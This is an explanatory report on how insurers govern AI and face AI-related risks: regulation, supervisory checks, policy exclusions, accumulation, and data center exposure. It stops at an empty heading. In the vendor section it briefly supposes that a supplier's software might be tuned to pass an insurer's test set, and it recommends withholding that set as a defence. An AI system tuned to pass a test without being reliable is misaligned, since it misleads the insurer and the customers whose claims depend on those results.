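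The bulletin calls for insurers to have a written AI programme, which Mondaq describes as covering governance, risk controls, audits and outside suppliers. It applies to the travel insurer's software, but it is guidance, not a model law or a regulation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. Its force comes from existing law. Wisconsin's version, the Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), says insurers' decisions made with AI must obey the laws on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination.

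So if the travel software discriminates illegally, the insurer has broken the law even if its programme looks good on paper. Not having a programme is probably not an offence in itself, but it would give a supervisor good reason to look more closely. The bulletin is also less strict about testing than about documentation. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that it only encourages insurers to test their models for errors and bias. An insurer could therefore follow most of the bulletin and still have little evidence that its AI works.

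The rules elsewhere differ in force and scope. This is the position in December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Scope | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Guidance | Insurers' AI in general, in states that adopt it | Adopted December 2023 |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Binding | Outside consumer data, and models that use it | In force since November 2023, amended October 2025 |
| New York Circular Letter No. 7 | Guidance | AI and outside data in underwriting and pricing | Issued July 2024 |
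| California solvency requirements | Binding | How AI and other risks could affect an insurer's finances | Final since autumn 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding | Risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance | From 2 December 2027 |
| EIOPA opinion | Guidance | Insurers' AI that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk | Issued August 2025 |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Guidance | All models at federally regulated insurers and banks | From 1 May 2027 |

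Colorado's regulation first applied to life insurers and now also covers private car and health insurers. It requires them to govern their use of outside consumer data, such as credit histories, because such data can act as a proxy for race. New York addresses the same concern through a circular letter explaining how the state's supervisor interprets existing law. Neither would do much about a travel insurer that wrongly refuses claims.

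California's new solvency requirements are the American rules closest to a rating agency's concerns. Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reports that insurers there will have to assess how AI, climate risks, cyber threats and other challenges could affect their finances. Most of the other rules aim to protect customers from unfair treatment, which affects creditors only indirectly.

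In the EU, high-risk AI will have to be accurate and robust, and will need technical documentation, data governance, activity logs and human oversight, according to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026). These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The high-risk category does not include car or home insurance, or private insurers' claims decisions. Leaving out claims decisions is strange from a customer's point of view, since a wrongly refused claim for $5,000 harms a customer far more than a premium that is 5% too high.

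The opinion by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, fills much of that gap. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI, without creating new duties. The LMA's summary includes controls proportionate to the risk, representative data, decisions that people can understand, and human control of critical decisions.

Canada's Guideline E-23 treats AI as a kind of model. The federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, expects insurers to keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk, and maintain controls until the model is withdrawn. The travel insurer took nearly the same steps. The guideline is not law, but an insurer that ignores it can expect trouble with its main supervisor. Because Canada is Morningstar DBRS's strongest market, many of the insurers it rates will have to prepare this evidence by May 2027 anyway.

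### How will American supervisors check?

The NAIC has been developing an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questions for examining insurers. Twelve states were due to pilot it between March and September 2026, according to *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, by Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues. By late March, the states had sent insurers their first inquiries or were about to, according to NAIC minutes. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC later widened the pilot to machine learning.

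The pilot mainly concerns harm to customers, such as inaccurate or discriminatory decisions. But the NAIC also asks whether a company's use of AI could weaken its finances, according to Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*. A supervisor that pursues this question seriously will need much the same information as a rating agency.

According to the governance software company Optro, the existing bulletin lets examiners request an insurer's written programme, staff training materials, supplier contracts, the checks it made before buying a system, and its tests for drift. Examiners can also ask about any AI the insurer deliberately left out of the programme.

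Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that the industry objected to the tool before the pilot began. Insurers have some reason to be wary. In *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, the law firm Foley & Lardner advises them to treat a pilot request as an early examination, because their answers may influence what supervisors look at later.

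The NAIC planned to publish a fifth version of its AI evaluation tool for comment in September, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). The AI governance company Monitaur expected a vote in November, after which every state could use the tool in routine examinations or send it out as a separate questionnaire. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025) reported that supervisors do not have to use the tool, so even after a vote, two equally careless insurers could face very different scrutiny depending on where they are based.

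### Models the insurer rents

American insurers are responsible for the fairness of their AI even when an outside company runs it, ThinkAdvisor (2023) reported when the NAIC adopted its bulletin. But the bulletin puts no direct duties on suppliers, and Sullivan & Cromwell recorded a concern that smaller insurers lack the market power to make suppliers comply. If the travel insurer pays $300,000 a year for its software, it may be one of the supplier's least important customers. The supplier may also rent the language model from an AI company that doesn't know the insurer.

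The supplier also has trade secrets to protect. Even if it disclosed everything, the insurer couldn't tell from the internal numbers of a large neural network how the model will treat a particular doctor's letter. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) reports that some organisations already use commercial language models in their daily work with little insight into what the models generate. It proposes adapting a model to insurance claims and testing it within an actuarial governance framework. This would give an insurer more control, but it requires specialists, whom small insurers are least able to afford.

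Responsibility becomes harder to trace when a system combines several suppliers' models. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute's *Actuarial Intelligence Bulletin* (2026) describes an AI agent that uses three language models, two computer vision systems and a risk assessment service, all from different suppliers. If the agent makes a wrong prediction, finding the cause may be impossible unless someone logged which version of each model it used.

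An insurer should therefore ask a supplier which models its software uses, and require notice before the supplier switches to a cheaper one. A new model could change which claims the travel software recommends refusing, even if the software looks the same to the employees who use it.

An insurer can learn a lot about a model without seeing inside it. The travel insurer could keep 500 old claims with known correct answers and run them through each new version before using it. If the new version changes its recommendation on 12 claims, a claims handler can read those 12 in an afternoon. The insurer should not share the 500 claims with the supplier, which might tune the software to pass the test.

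The contract should let the insurer stay on the old version while it tests the new one, and give the insurer access to its own records after the contract ends. A small insurer may be unable to negotiate these terms, but it can still limit what the software may do on its own.

Supervisors are considering regulating suppliers more directly. According to the AI software company Respan (2026), an NAIC working group outlined a registry in March 2026 in which companies that sell AI to insurers would have to register and disclose information. Insurers would no longer each have to ask every supplier the same questions, but they would still be responsible for the results of the AI they use.

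### How far have insurers come?

The LMA (2026) surveyed the Lloyd's market in unusual detail and published the results alongside its toolkit. It received 39 responses from risk and operations staff at businesses that together have more than 60% of Lloyd's underwriting capacity, which is roughly the amount of premium they may accept, and it interviewed 11 participants.

Of the respondents, 72% had an AI governance framework and another 21% were developing one. Fewer reported the practices that make a framework useful. Sixty-two percent required human review of AI outputs, 54% had assigned each system to a particular person or team, and just over 40% had robust validation and testing. Thirty-six percent had not yet fully defined accountability.

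About 28 respondents had a framework, but only about 17 had robust testing. At least 11 therefore had a framework without robust tests to show whether the AI works. Some of them may have had nothing worth testing, because the most common uses were still tasks such as summarising reports and writing meeting notes.

To manage suppliers, over 60% of respondents relied on contract clauses, such as limits on the use of data or rights to audit. One in four mentioned only general supplier controls, none specific to AI. A right to audit protects an insurer only if it has someone who can do the audit, and the LMA found that few respondents had hired AI specialists.

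The LMA's *AI Adoption Toolkit* (2026), the web page that introduces the guidance, says that AI adoption at Lloyd's more than doubled in a year. The increase was probably real, since only 25% of participants reported using AI at work in the previous survey, compared with most in the new one. Its size is uncertain because the LMA sent the earlier survey to chief risk officers and chief actuaries, while the later one included operations staff, who may know of more uses. Lloyd's specialises in large and unusual risks, so its members have less use for automatic claims decisions than an insurer of millions of cars.

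The LMA concluded that its members were building governance ahead of large-scale use. Research released on 1 December 2026 suggests that among actuaries, who calculate insurers' prices and reserves, use is ahead of governance. It is the first report of the Foresight Project, by the Society of Actuaries (2026) and MIT's FutureTech research group. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the study's finding that frameworks built for deterministic models are straining under generative AI.

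Unlike a deterministic model, a generative model may give different answers to the same input. Suppose the travel software misreads a certain kind of letter one time in 20. Testing a claim with such a letter once would probably miss the fault, and testing it ten times would catch it only about 40% of the time. An insurer that tests generative AI the way it tested its old pricing formula can therefore approve software with errors that the tests were unlikely to reveal.

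Rosanes describes the research as exploratory. An exploratory study can identify a problem, but it can't establish what share of insurers have it. The research doesn't really contradict the LMA's survey, since an insurer can have a framework that doesn't suit the AI it later buys.

Traditional model risk management, which banks and insurers use to control their models, assumes that a model stays fixed between formal tests, works separately from other models, and can be judged against historical data. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) argues that generative AI violates all three assumptions.

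That is too sweeping for many insurers. The travel insurer can compare the model's recommendations with old claims and, if its contract allows, keep the model fixed. Historical data is less help with a chatbot, whose answers can be accurate but still mislead customers or treat some of them unfairly. Plenty of insurers' AI isn't generative, and the older controls should still work for a model that estimates repair costs from photographs.

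### Does governance turn into paperwork?

Some people who run these frameworks have doubts. The questions the LMA collected from industry leaders included whether an AI framework delivers real value or is "just a box-ticking exercise". One article in Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026), a May bulletin on AI, is subtitled "Why AI Feels Fast but Works Slow".

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more specifically that the main governance frameworks set out what an organisation should monitor and document, but generally offer no quantitative way to decide how much authority to give AI as the evidence changes. The travel insurer could follow every rule in the table above without learning whether its software should pay claims of up to $500 or $5,000.

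The insurer can work that out from its test results, but would have to guess if it had never measured its error rates. Suppose the software wrongly pays 2% of claims and employees wrongly pay 1%. Using the software then costs an extra 1% of the claim on average, but saves 20 minutes of an employee's time, worth about $17. The software is cheaper for claims below about $1,700, so the $1,500 limit is sensible. If the software's error rate rose to 3%, the limit should fall to about $850.

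This insurer can also easily estimate the costs of governance. If the software pays 30,000 claims a year averaging $500, it saves about $350,000 a year after allowing for its extra errors. Reviewing refusals costs $60,000 a year at $50 an hour, and checking 100 paid claims a month costs $20,000 a year. The two tests before launch cost about $67,000. The controls therefore take around 40% of the saving in the first year and less than a quarter after that.

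If approval takes six months longer than necessary, the insurer loses $175,000 of savings, which is more than the first year of controls costs. A committee that meets only once a quarter could waste half of that without making anything safer. Critics who say governance slows useful adoption are therefore often right about waiting times, even where the checks are worthwhile.

It is also right about applying the same checks to every use of AI. For tools that draft emails or summarise documents, the LMA's toolkit suggests little more than an inventory entry, training and a general policy. The toolkit's launch announcement, also by the LMA (2026), encourages firms to start with such lower-risk uses and expand gradually. An insurer that uses AI only for these tasks will face little risk from it but will probably not save much, since the larger savings come from letting software handle claims and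 underwriting.

The finances are worse for a smaller insurer. If the travel insurer handled 4,000 claims a year instead of 40,000, it would save $35,000, but the two tests alone would cost nearly twice that. It could test fewer claims, but would then know less about the error rate. Sharing test results with other customers of the same supplier would help, provided their policies and claims are similar enough.

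Governance is more than paperwork if its results change what the insurer does. The travel insurer rejected the software after the first test, limited what the software could pay, and investigated when refusals rose. If an insurer with dozens of AI systems has never delayed, restricted or withdrawn one, its approval process is probably a formality.

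## How do AI risks reach insurers through their policies and investments?

An insurer is exposed to AI risks even if it tests all its software perfectly or uses no AI itself. Some of its customers' mistakes with AI lead to claims. Its investments may include loans to AI data centers, which the December 2026 commentary probably covered too.

### Silent AI cover

Suppose a furniture company uses a language model to write the assembly instructions for a bookcase. The model leaves out the step of anchoring the bookcase to the wall, nobody notices, and one falls on a customer, who sues for $400,000. The company has commercial general liability insurance, the standard policy covering a business's liability for injuries and property damage. The policy covers injuries from the company's products and doesn't mention AI, so the insurer pays, just as it would if an employee had written the instructions.

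Silent AI cover is cover for AI-caused losses under a policy that neither includes nor excludes them by name. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies.

Silent cover isn't always underpriced. If language models make about as many mistakes as the people they replace, the furniture company costs about as much to insure as before. The insurer has a problem if the models make more mistakes, or if many customers make the same mistake at once.

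An insurer may also struggle to find all its AI exposure across different types of policy. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), directors' and officers' insurance may pay when investors sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do. If an AI logistics system fails and interrupts a business, cyber or property insurance may pay.

### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. Since January 2026 it has offered them three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each:

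| Form | Type of cover | Losses excluded if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes harms such as libel. If the furniture company's policy included CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse to pay for the bookcase accident. If it included CG 40 48 instead, the insurer would still have to pay, because the customer's injury was physical. CG 35 08 would matter if the company had bought its product cover separately.

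The exclusions are broad because a loss only has to arise out of generative AI. Rosanes explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a building contractor who used AI for one estimate and did everything else conventionally could lose cover for a later claim on that project. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, also defines generative AI broadly, to include any learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". Lyons gives the example of a factory camera system that passes a whole run of defective products. A court may have to decide whether "pass" counts as a response, and as of July 2026 no leading case had shown how courts would read these exclusions.

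The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance, professional liability insurance and cover for people who manage others' money, such as pension trustees. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the text. The exclusion defines AI to include systems that make predictions or recommendations, so it covers much more than chatbots. It applies to claims over a customer's inadequate AI policies or training, and to claims that a customer failed to detect content someone else made with AI. For example, if an accountant approves an invoice that a fraudster forged with AI and her client sues her for missing the forgery, Berkley could refuse to pay, even if she has never used AI.

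### What the 2,370 filings show

Mills reports that about 2,370 filings for such exclusions were in force across 49 states by July 2026, a figure from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes reports that the company searched state records up to 31 July and found 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were in force. Only Minnesota had none.

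The figure is a sound count of filings, but it is weak evidence of how many customers have lost cover. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states may add 40 records without putting the exclusion in a single policy. The count therefore doesn't support the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, although Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed exclusions by April.

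*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", the trade association for independent insurance agents, describes a filed form as a tool that insurers hold in reserve. It reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings in early 2026. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. However, the Trades Coverage count leaves out most specialist insurers that don't need state approval for their wording, and those insurers may use exclusions more freely.

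An exclusion prevents losses but may drive away customers. If the furniture company's insurer adds CG 40 47, the company can look for a competitor that hasn't, and falling commercial premiums make one easier to find. Insurers that keep silent cover could then attract the businesses that rely most on AI without charging them more for it, so policy wording can cause adverse selection just as a pricing model can.

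### Policies that name AI

Insurers can also cover AI losses explicitly and charge for that cover. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a policy from Testudo, a start-up that sells insurance on behalf of Lloyd's insurers. The policy covers injuries, property damage, financial losses, copyright infringement and data leaks caused by generative AI. Testudo designed it for companies that use other companies' AI, and planned at first to turn away those that develop or customise models. Munich Re and Armilla, another start-up at Lloyd's, also sell AI cover.

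Some British insurers now state in their ordinary commercial policies that they cover AI losses, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Mills adds that explicit cover in London usually comes with a lower limit for AI losses. Trades Coverage found no state-approved insurer offering American contractors a separate policy to replace the cover that the exclusions remove.

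Naming AI in a policy lets the insurer ask customers how they use AI, set a price for the risk and limit what it will pay, although it doesn't make the losses smaller. The insurer can't do any of these things for a risk it hasn't noticed.

### When one fault causes a thousand claims

Insurance works because customers' losses are mostly unrelated. One driver's crash doesn't make another's more likely, so an insurer with many drivers can predict its total claims fairly well. Claims are harder to predict when many customers rely on the same few AI models, because one common cause can then produce losses on many policies at once. Insurers call this accumulation.

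Suppose an insurer has 1,000 business customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of an AI error that leads to a $100,000 claim. In one case, each customer has its own software and the errors are independent. In the other, they all use the same model, which has a 1% chance a year of a fault that harms them all.

| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | $1 million | $1 million |
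| Chance of a year without claims | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance of claims above $2 million | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Claims if the shared model fails | – | $100 million |

If the insurer charges each customer $1,500, it collects $1.5 million a year and makes an average profit of $500,000 before expenses in both versions. But if it has $20 million of capital, a fault in the shared model would cost five times that amount.

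The risk would not show up in the accounts. The insurer with the shared model has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, so it would probably look far more profitable than the other one. A rating analyst who relied on past loss ratios would prefer the wrong insurer.

Real portfolios lie between these extremes. Companies use the same model for different tasks, and many would catch an error before it hurt anyone. But even if the fault led to claims from only one customer in ten, the insurer would lose $10 million, or half its capital.

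An insurer with 1,000 customers could limit AI losses to $10,000 per customer, which would cap the damage from a complete failure at $10 million. It could also insure no more than 100 customers that use any one model. That is harder, because customers may not know which model is inside their software, and the supplier can switch models without telling them.

The LMA advises insurers to analyse accumulation scenario by scenario instead of making general statements about AI risk, according to Mills. For example, an insurer might ask which of its policies would pay if, for a month, a popular model gave wrong advice about dismissing employees. These could include professional liability cover for law firms that passed on the advice and employment cover for companies that followed it.

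Reinsurers have the same problem on a larger scale, because the customers of insurers in ten different countries may all use the same model.

Umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the limit of an ordinary policy, accounted for about 40% of the generative AI exclusions filed in early 2026, Big "I" reports. They also accounted for about 40% of exclusion filings on all subjects, according to Insuraviews, which collected the filings, so AI doesn't stand out. This weakens the evidence that insurers already fear very large AI losses, which some observers believe, and that they were protecting umbrella and excess policies first, which Insuraviews' analysts thought.

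### Data centers as insured buildings

A single AI data center campus can be worth more than insurers are collectively willing to cover. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* values the largest campuses at $20 billion to $30 billion, compared with insurance limits of $5 billion to $10 billion for the largest bridges and tunnels. S&P expects data centers to generate $10 billion in new premiums in 2026, about twice the size of the aviation insurance market.

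Munich Re offers up to about $250 million of net cover for one data center construction project, according to brokers cited by Snape in *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers*. If each insurer offered that much, it would take 80 to cover a $20 billion campus. S&P found that some large insurers now offer limits in the low billions, but they keep only a modest part of the risk and pass on the rest.

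As much as half the cost of the largest campuses may therefore be uninsured, according to an estimate that the construction magazine ENR attributes to S&P. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the same proportion. The gap exists partly because owners often base their cover on the probable maximum loss, the most they expect one plausible event to destroy. If the owner of a $24 billion campus with six buildings of equal value thinks a tornado could hit three at most, it may buy $12 billion of cover. If a wider tornado destroyed more than three, the owner would have to pay for the additional buildings.

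That assumption matters because Swiss Re's *Data centers* estimates that around 40% of American data center capacity could be in significant tornado zones. The value of a large campus also roughly doubles once its chips arrive, so a limit that was high enough for the empty buildings may be too low a month later.

Uninsured losses are mainly a problem for owners and lenders, because an insurer never owes more than the policy limit. The greater danger for an insurer is covering the same site under several policies without realising it. Urosevic (2026), in *Insurers warned over 'invisible' accumulation risk in hyperscale data centers*, reports S&P's warning that the same risk can reappear across policies and reinsurance contracts. Suppose an insurer covers $150 million of a campus's buildings, $50 million of its lost income and $50 million of the builder's liability, and also reinsures another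 insurer's $100 million of cover on the same buildings. One explosion could cost it $350 million, although no department has agreed to more than $150 million.

S&P didn't expect data centers to affect insurers' ratings soon, because the amounts each insurer kept were still small. Urosevic reports in *Data centre boom leaves hyperscalers self insuring billions, S&P says* that the technology companies also keep much of the risk themselves, often through captives, which are insurance companies they own.

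### Data centers as investments

Insurers also lend money to data centers, so they can lose money on the uninsured half as well. If a tornado destroys more of a campus than the insurance covers, the owner may be unable to repay its loans. An insurance group could prudently refuse to cover the top $12 billion of a campus and still bear part of that loss through its investments. Some projects have extra guarantees against this, as Carrier Management notes of the Hyperion data center.

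A lender usually depends more on a building's tenant than on the building itself. Suppose insurers lend $1 billion for a data center, and a technology company agrees to rent it for 15 years with the right to leave after five. If the company leaves when the owner still owes $700 million, and the empty building sells for $500 million, the insurers lose $200 million. The quality of the loan depends heavily on the tenant's right to leave early and on whether the builder finishes on time.

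*Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report from June that the NAIC was reviewing insurers' data center holdings and the ratings behind them. Many of these projects had investment-grade ratings while they were still under construction. Most of the ratings are private, so other investors can't see them, but insurers have to file them with the NAIC because the ratings determine how much capital an insurer needs. A rating that is too generous leaves the insurer with too little capital to absorb losses.

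Since January 2026, the NAIC has had the power to override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches. So if an agency rates a loan BBB and the NAIC's analysts would rate it BB+, two notches lower, the loan keeps its investment-grade rating even though the analysts consider it below investment grade.

The review is part of a wider effort. In September the NAIC proposed or adopted closer checks on the ratings and valuation of insurers' $1.2 trillion of private credit (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*). Loans to data centers are only part of that total, and a public figure for them is hard to find.

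Local opposition adds to the uncertainty. S&P warned in October that construction bans and cancellations could lead to data center downgrades, according to Insurance Journal's *Data Centers Face Downgrade Risk Amid Local Pushback, S&P Says* (2026). A ban hurts lenders to half-built campuses but could help lenders to finished ones by keeping out competitors.

Insurers can take on the risk of data center debt by agreeing to pay banks if borrowers default. Beinsure's *HSBC Holdings seeks credit risk insurance for AI data center loans* (2026) reports that HSBC has held early talks with insurers about covering its data center loans, and that Barclays is exploring cover for more than $10 billion of AI-related debt. According to the broker WTW, some credit insurers are already close to the maximum exposure they want to data centers.

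### Can insurers trust private ratings?

A 2026 working paper from Columbia Business School found that bonds with private ratings were more likely to become impaired than public bonds with the same rating. A bond is impaired when an insurer lowers its recorded value because the insurer no longer expects to get all its money back. The researchers estimated that American life insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if ratings matched how the bonds had performed.

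According to Rosanes in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*, KBRA replied that the researchers should have looked at defaults or expected losses, and that they had inferred inflated ratings without measuring them directly. KBRA put the paper's own result at about $4 billion. It has an obvious interest in defending ratings, but its objection is reasonable because insurers use some judgement in deciding when to record an impairment.

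Neither number is alarming for the industry as a whole. American life insurers held $807 billion of private and illiquid bonds at the end of 2025, according to Moody's, and $4.5 billion is less than 0.6% of that. The shortfall could still be serious for a few insurers if they hold most of the overrated bonds. The study covers private ratings in general, so it gives the NAIC a reason to check the ratings of data center debt but doesn't show that they are wrong.

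### What if the AI boom ends?

Fitch warned in July 2026 that a fall in the AI market had become one of two dominant short-term risks to credit worldwide. Jones (2026), in *Fitch Warns AI Market Correction Emerging as Major Global Credit Risk*, reports that American share prices were close to their dotcom-era levels relative to long-run earnings. Six companies, including Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle, had together issued $182 billion of investment-grade bonds. Fitch expected capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to rise by more than 75% in 2026, to $700 billion.

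An insurer could lose money on its investments and its policies at the same time. Suppose an insurer has $1.5 billion of investments and $500 million of equity. Its investments include $75 million in data center loans, which lose 30% of their value, and $75 million in technology companies' bonds, which lose 10%, for a total loss of $30 million. It also pays $20 million to banks whose data center loans it insured, and $10 million under directors' and officers' policies because shareholders sue companies that exaggerated their AI. Together, the losses come to $60 million, or 12% of its equity. That is as much as the mispricing failure in the earlier example, though nothing went wrong with the insurer's own software.

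Such a loss would hurt but not bankrupt the insurer. This fits Fitch's tests in October, in which insurers were relatively insulated from AI-related shocks. An insurer with three times as much in AI-related debt and credit insurance would be much worse off.

### How much of this can AI governance reduce?

An insurer's AI governance concerns the AI it uses itself, so it has little effect on most of these risks.

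| Risk | Effect of the insurer's own AI governance | Main way to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' AI errors | Small | Questions to customers, prices, limits and exclusions |
| Accumulation through a shared model | Some | Limits on total exposure, reinsurance |
| Damage to an insured data center | None | A limit for each site across all policies |
| Default on a data center loan | None | Credit analysis, limits on lending to one sector |
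| A fall in the AI market | None | Varied investments, enough capital |

The last three are ordinary underwriting and investment decisions, which rating analysts already examine under risk profile and capitalisation. An insurer that uses no AI could have a tenth of its investments in data centers, and an analyst who looked only at its AI governance would miss that exposure.

Customers' AI governance matters more for the first risk. Mills reports that underwriters now routinely ask businesses for a list of their AI systems, their test procedures and their contracts with suppliers. If an employee of the furniture company had checked every set of instructions before printing, the bookcase would probably have been safe. An insurer whose own staff have tested AI is better able to judge whether customers actually carry out the checks they describe.

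An insurer's own AI inventory can also help it assess accumulation risk by showing whether it depends on the same models as its customers. If a model gives bad advice to a thousand businesses and the insurer uses the same model to process claims forms, it may have to switch the model off just as those businesses' claims arrive.

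## Do other rating agencies agree, and has any rating changed?

Most other agencies agree with Morningstar DBRS that AI will help some insurers more than others, but they generally expect the effect on credit to be small or gradual. S&P didn't mention AI in the reasons it gave for its recent rating changes at reinsurers.

### Warnings to slow adopters

In February 2025, five months before Dreff and colleagues published their commentary, KBRA argued that insurers using AI well could become more efficient and please more customers, affecting both revenue and expenses. But it thought these benefits could soon become "table stakes", which every insurer needs to compete. Slow adopters would then lose ground without fast ones gaining a lasting advantage, so AI might lead to more downgrades than upgrades.

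KBRA also recommended fitting AI into an insurer's existing risk management. On that view, an analyst has little reason to grade AI governance separately. KBRA published a follow-up, *Beyond the AI Hype*, on 11 November 2026, about three weeks before the news about Morningstar DBRS.

According to Moody's, the danger of adopting AI slowly depends on how fast AI improves. Finextra's *Moody's warns slow AI adoption could erode margins and market share* describes two scenarios that the agency set out in November 2025. In the conservative one, AI's abilities level off fairly early and companies become only modestly more efficient. In the optimistic one, AI takes over larger parts of the work, and slow adopters face a far greater risk of losing business to competitors.

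By August 2026, Moody's expected AI's benefits for insurers to be material but gradual, according to Mixides. It thought motor insurers would have to pass on some of their savings, because customers can easily compare policies and switch. Life insurers have more complicated products and longer customer relationships, so Moody's expected AI to change them less but thought they might keep more of the gains. A motor insurer that is slow to adopt AI is therefore at more risk than a slow life insurer, because it will have to match the prices of competitors that have cut their costs.

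Moody's and Morningstar DBRS disagree about which insurers are in the weakest position. Dreff and colleagues at Morningstar DBRS worried about small insurers, which have less data and less developed risk management. Moody's thought mid-sized insurers might struggle most, because they have fewer resources than large competitors but more complex operations than small ones, which may have only one old computer system to replace.

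Both could be right, because Moody's was mainly discussing who can rebuild their work around AI, and Dreff and colleagues were discussing who can control it. A small insurer could adopt AI quickly but govern it poorly if, for example, it installed rented claims software in three months and had nobody qualified to test it.

AM Best expects the savings from AI to take longer than many insurers expect. Nearly 60% of the insurers and agents surveyed in AM Best (2026) expected AI to transform their business within one to three years, but Jason Hopper, an associate director at the agency, said the cost benefits "will likely take years to materialize". If he is right, slow adopters have some time before their higher costs affect their earnings.

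AM Best can also formally account for slow adoption. Since 2020 it has rated insurers' innovation on a five-step scale from "minimal" to "leader", based on both inputs, such as leadership and resources, and results. This assessment is part of AM Best's view of an insurer's business profile, which roughly corresponds to franchise strength at Morningstar DBRS. An insurer that is slow to adopt AI could score badly if its competitors are using AI to improve. But the scale doesn't measure how well insurers control what they launch, so an insurer could score well with successful software that it has barely tested.

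### Does S&P agree about governance?

S&P comes closest to Morningstar DBRS's emphasis on governance. In September 2026, Recamara reported S&P's view that AI governance will separate the winning insurers from the laggards.

In S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026), 78% of the reinsurers surveyed had an AI governance framework and the other 22% were developing one. All of them said they had processes to catch and limit failures of their AI models. These figures suggest that the quality of a reinsurer's AI governance will be hard to judge from outside, because once every reinsurer has a framework, analysts can't tell a good one from a bad one just by checking that it exists.

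The survey is also small. S&P's respondents came from a group of 20 reinsurers, and the percentages fit either nine respondents or 18, so the 22% may be only two companies. Every respondent named the lack of transparency in AI's decisions as one of the most significant risks, and 75% said the same of false information. A reinsurer can have these problems with or without a framework.

AM Best gives governance less prominence than Morningstar DBRS does. In August 2026, it described reinsurers as evaluating AI for tasks such as claims administration and underwriting support, according to *Record Capital Tests Global Reinsurance Market Discipline*. It listed governance as one of nine challenges, alongside poor data, bias, a shortage of skilled staff and dependence on suppliers. Several of the others are partly governance problems, so the agencies may differ mainly in how they label the risks.

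### Are the companies that sell insurance in more danger?

Moody's and Fitch both expect AI to disrupt the sale of insurance more than insurance itself. Recamara (2026), in *Moody's: retail P&C distribution faces the fastest AI disruption*, reports that Moody's considers the retail distribution of property and casualty insurance more exposed to AI disruption in the near term than any other financial business line it examined. Much of this work is finding quotes for standard policies, which customers can increasingly do with AI. In Moody's base case, most firms have 12 to 18 months to adapt.

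This timetable is consistent with the agency's expectation of gradual gains for insurers. A broker can lose business within a year if its customers start asking a chatbot for quotes, while an insurer may need several years to connect AI to its old claims systems.

Insurers could gain or lose from the change. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in premiums and pays brokers a 15% commission. If half its sales move to a channel that costs 10%, it saves $25 million a year, or 2.5 points on its expense ratio, compared with the two points the faster insurer saved in the earlier example. But AI may also show those customers a cheaper competitor, and an insurer whose systems can't produce an automatic quote may not appear in the comparison.

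Moody's also places insurance among the sectors with the greatest potential gains from AI by 2030, in both of the scenarios it considers most likely. It puts business process outsourcing in the same group, while Fitch gave that business a score of 80 in its stress test, which indicates strong pressure on ratings. These views are compatible, because AI could halve an outsourcing company's labour costs and also let its customers do the work themselves. Insurers are better protected from that danger, because customers who use AI for all their paperwork still need someone to cover losses such as a house fire.

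### What did Fitch's stress test measure?

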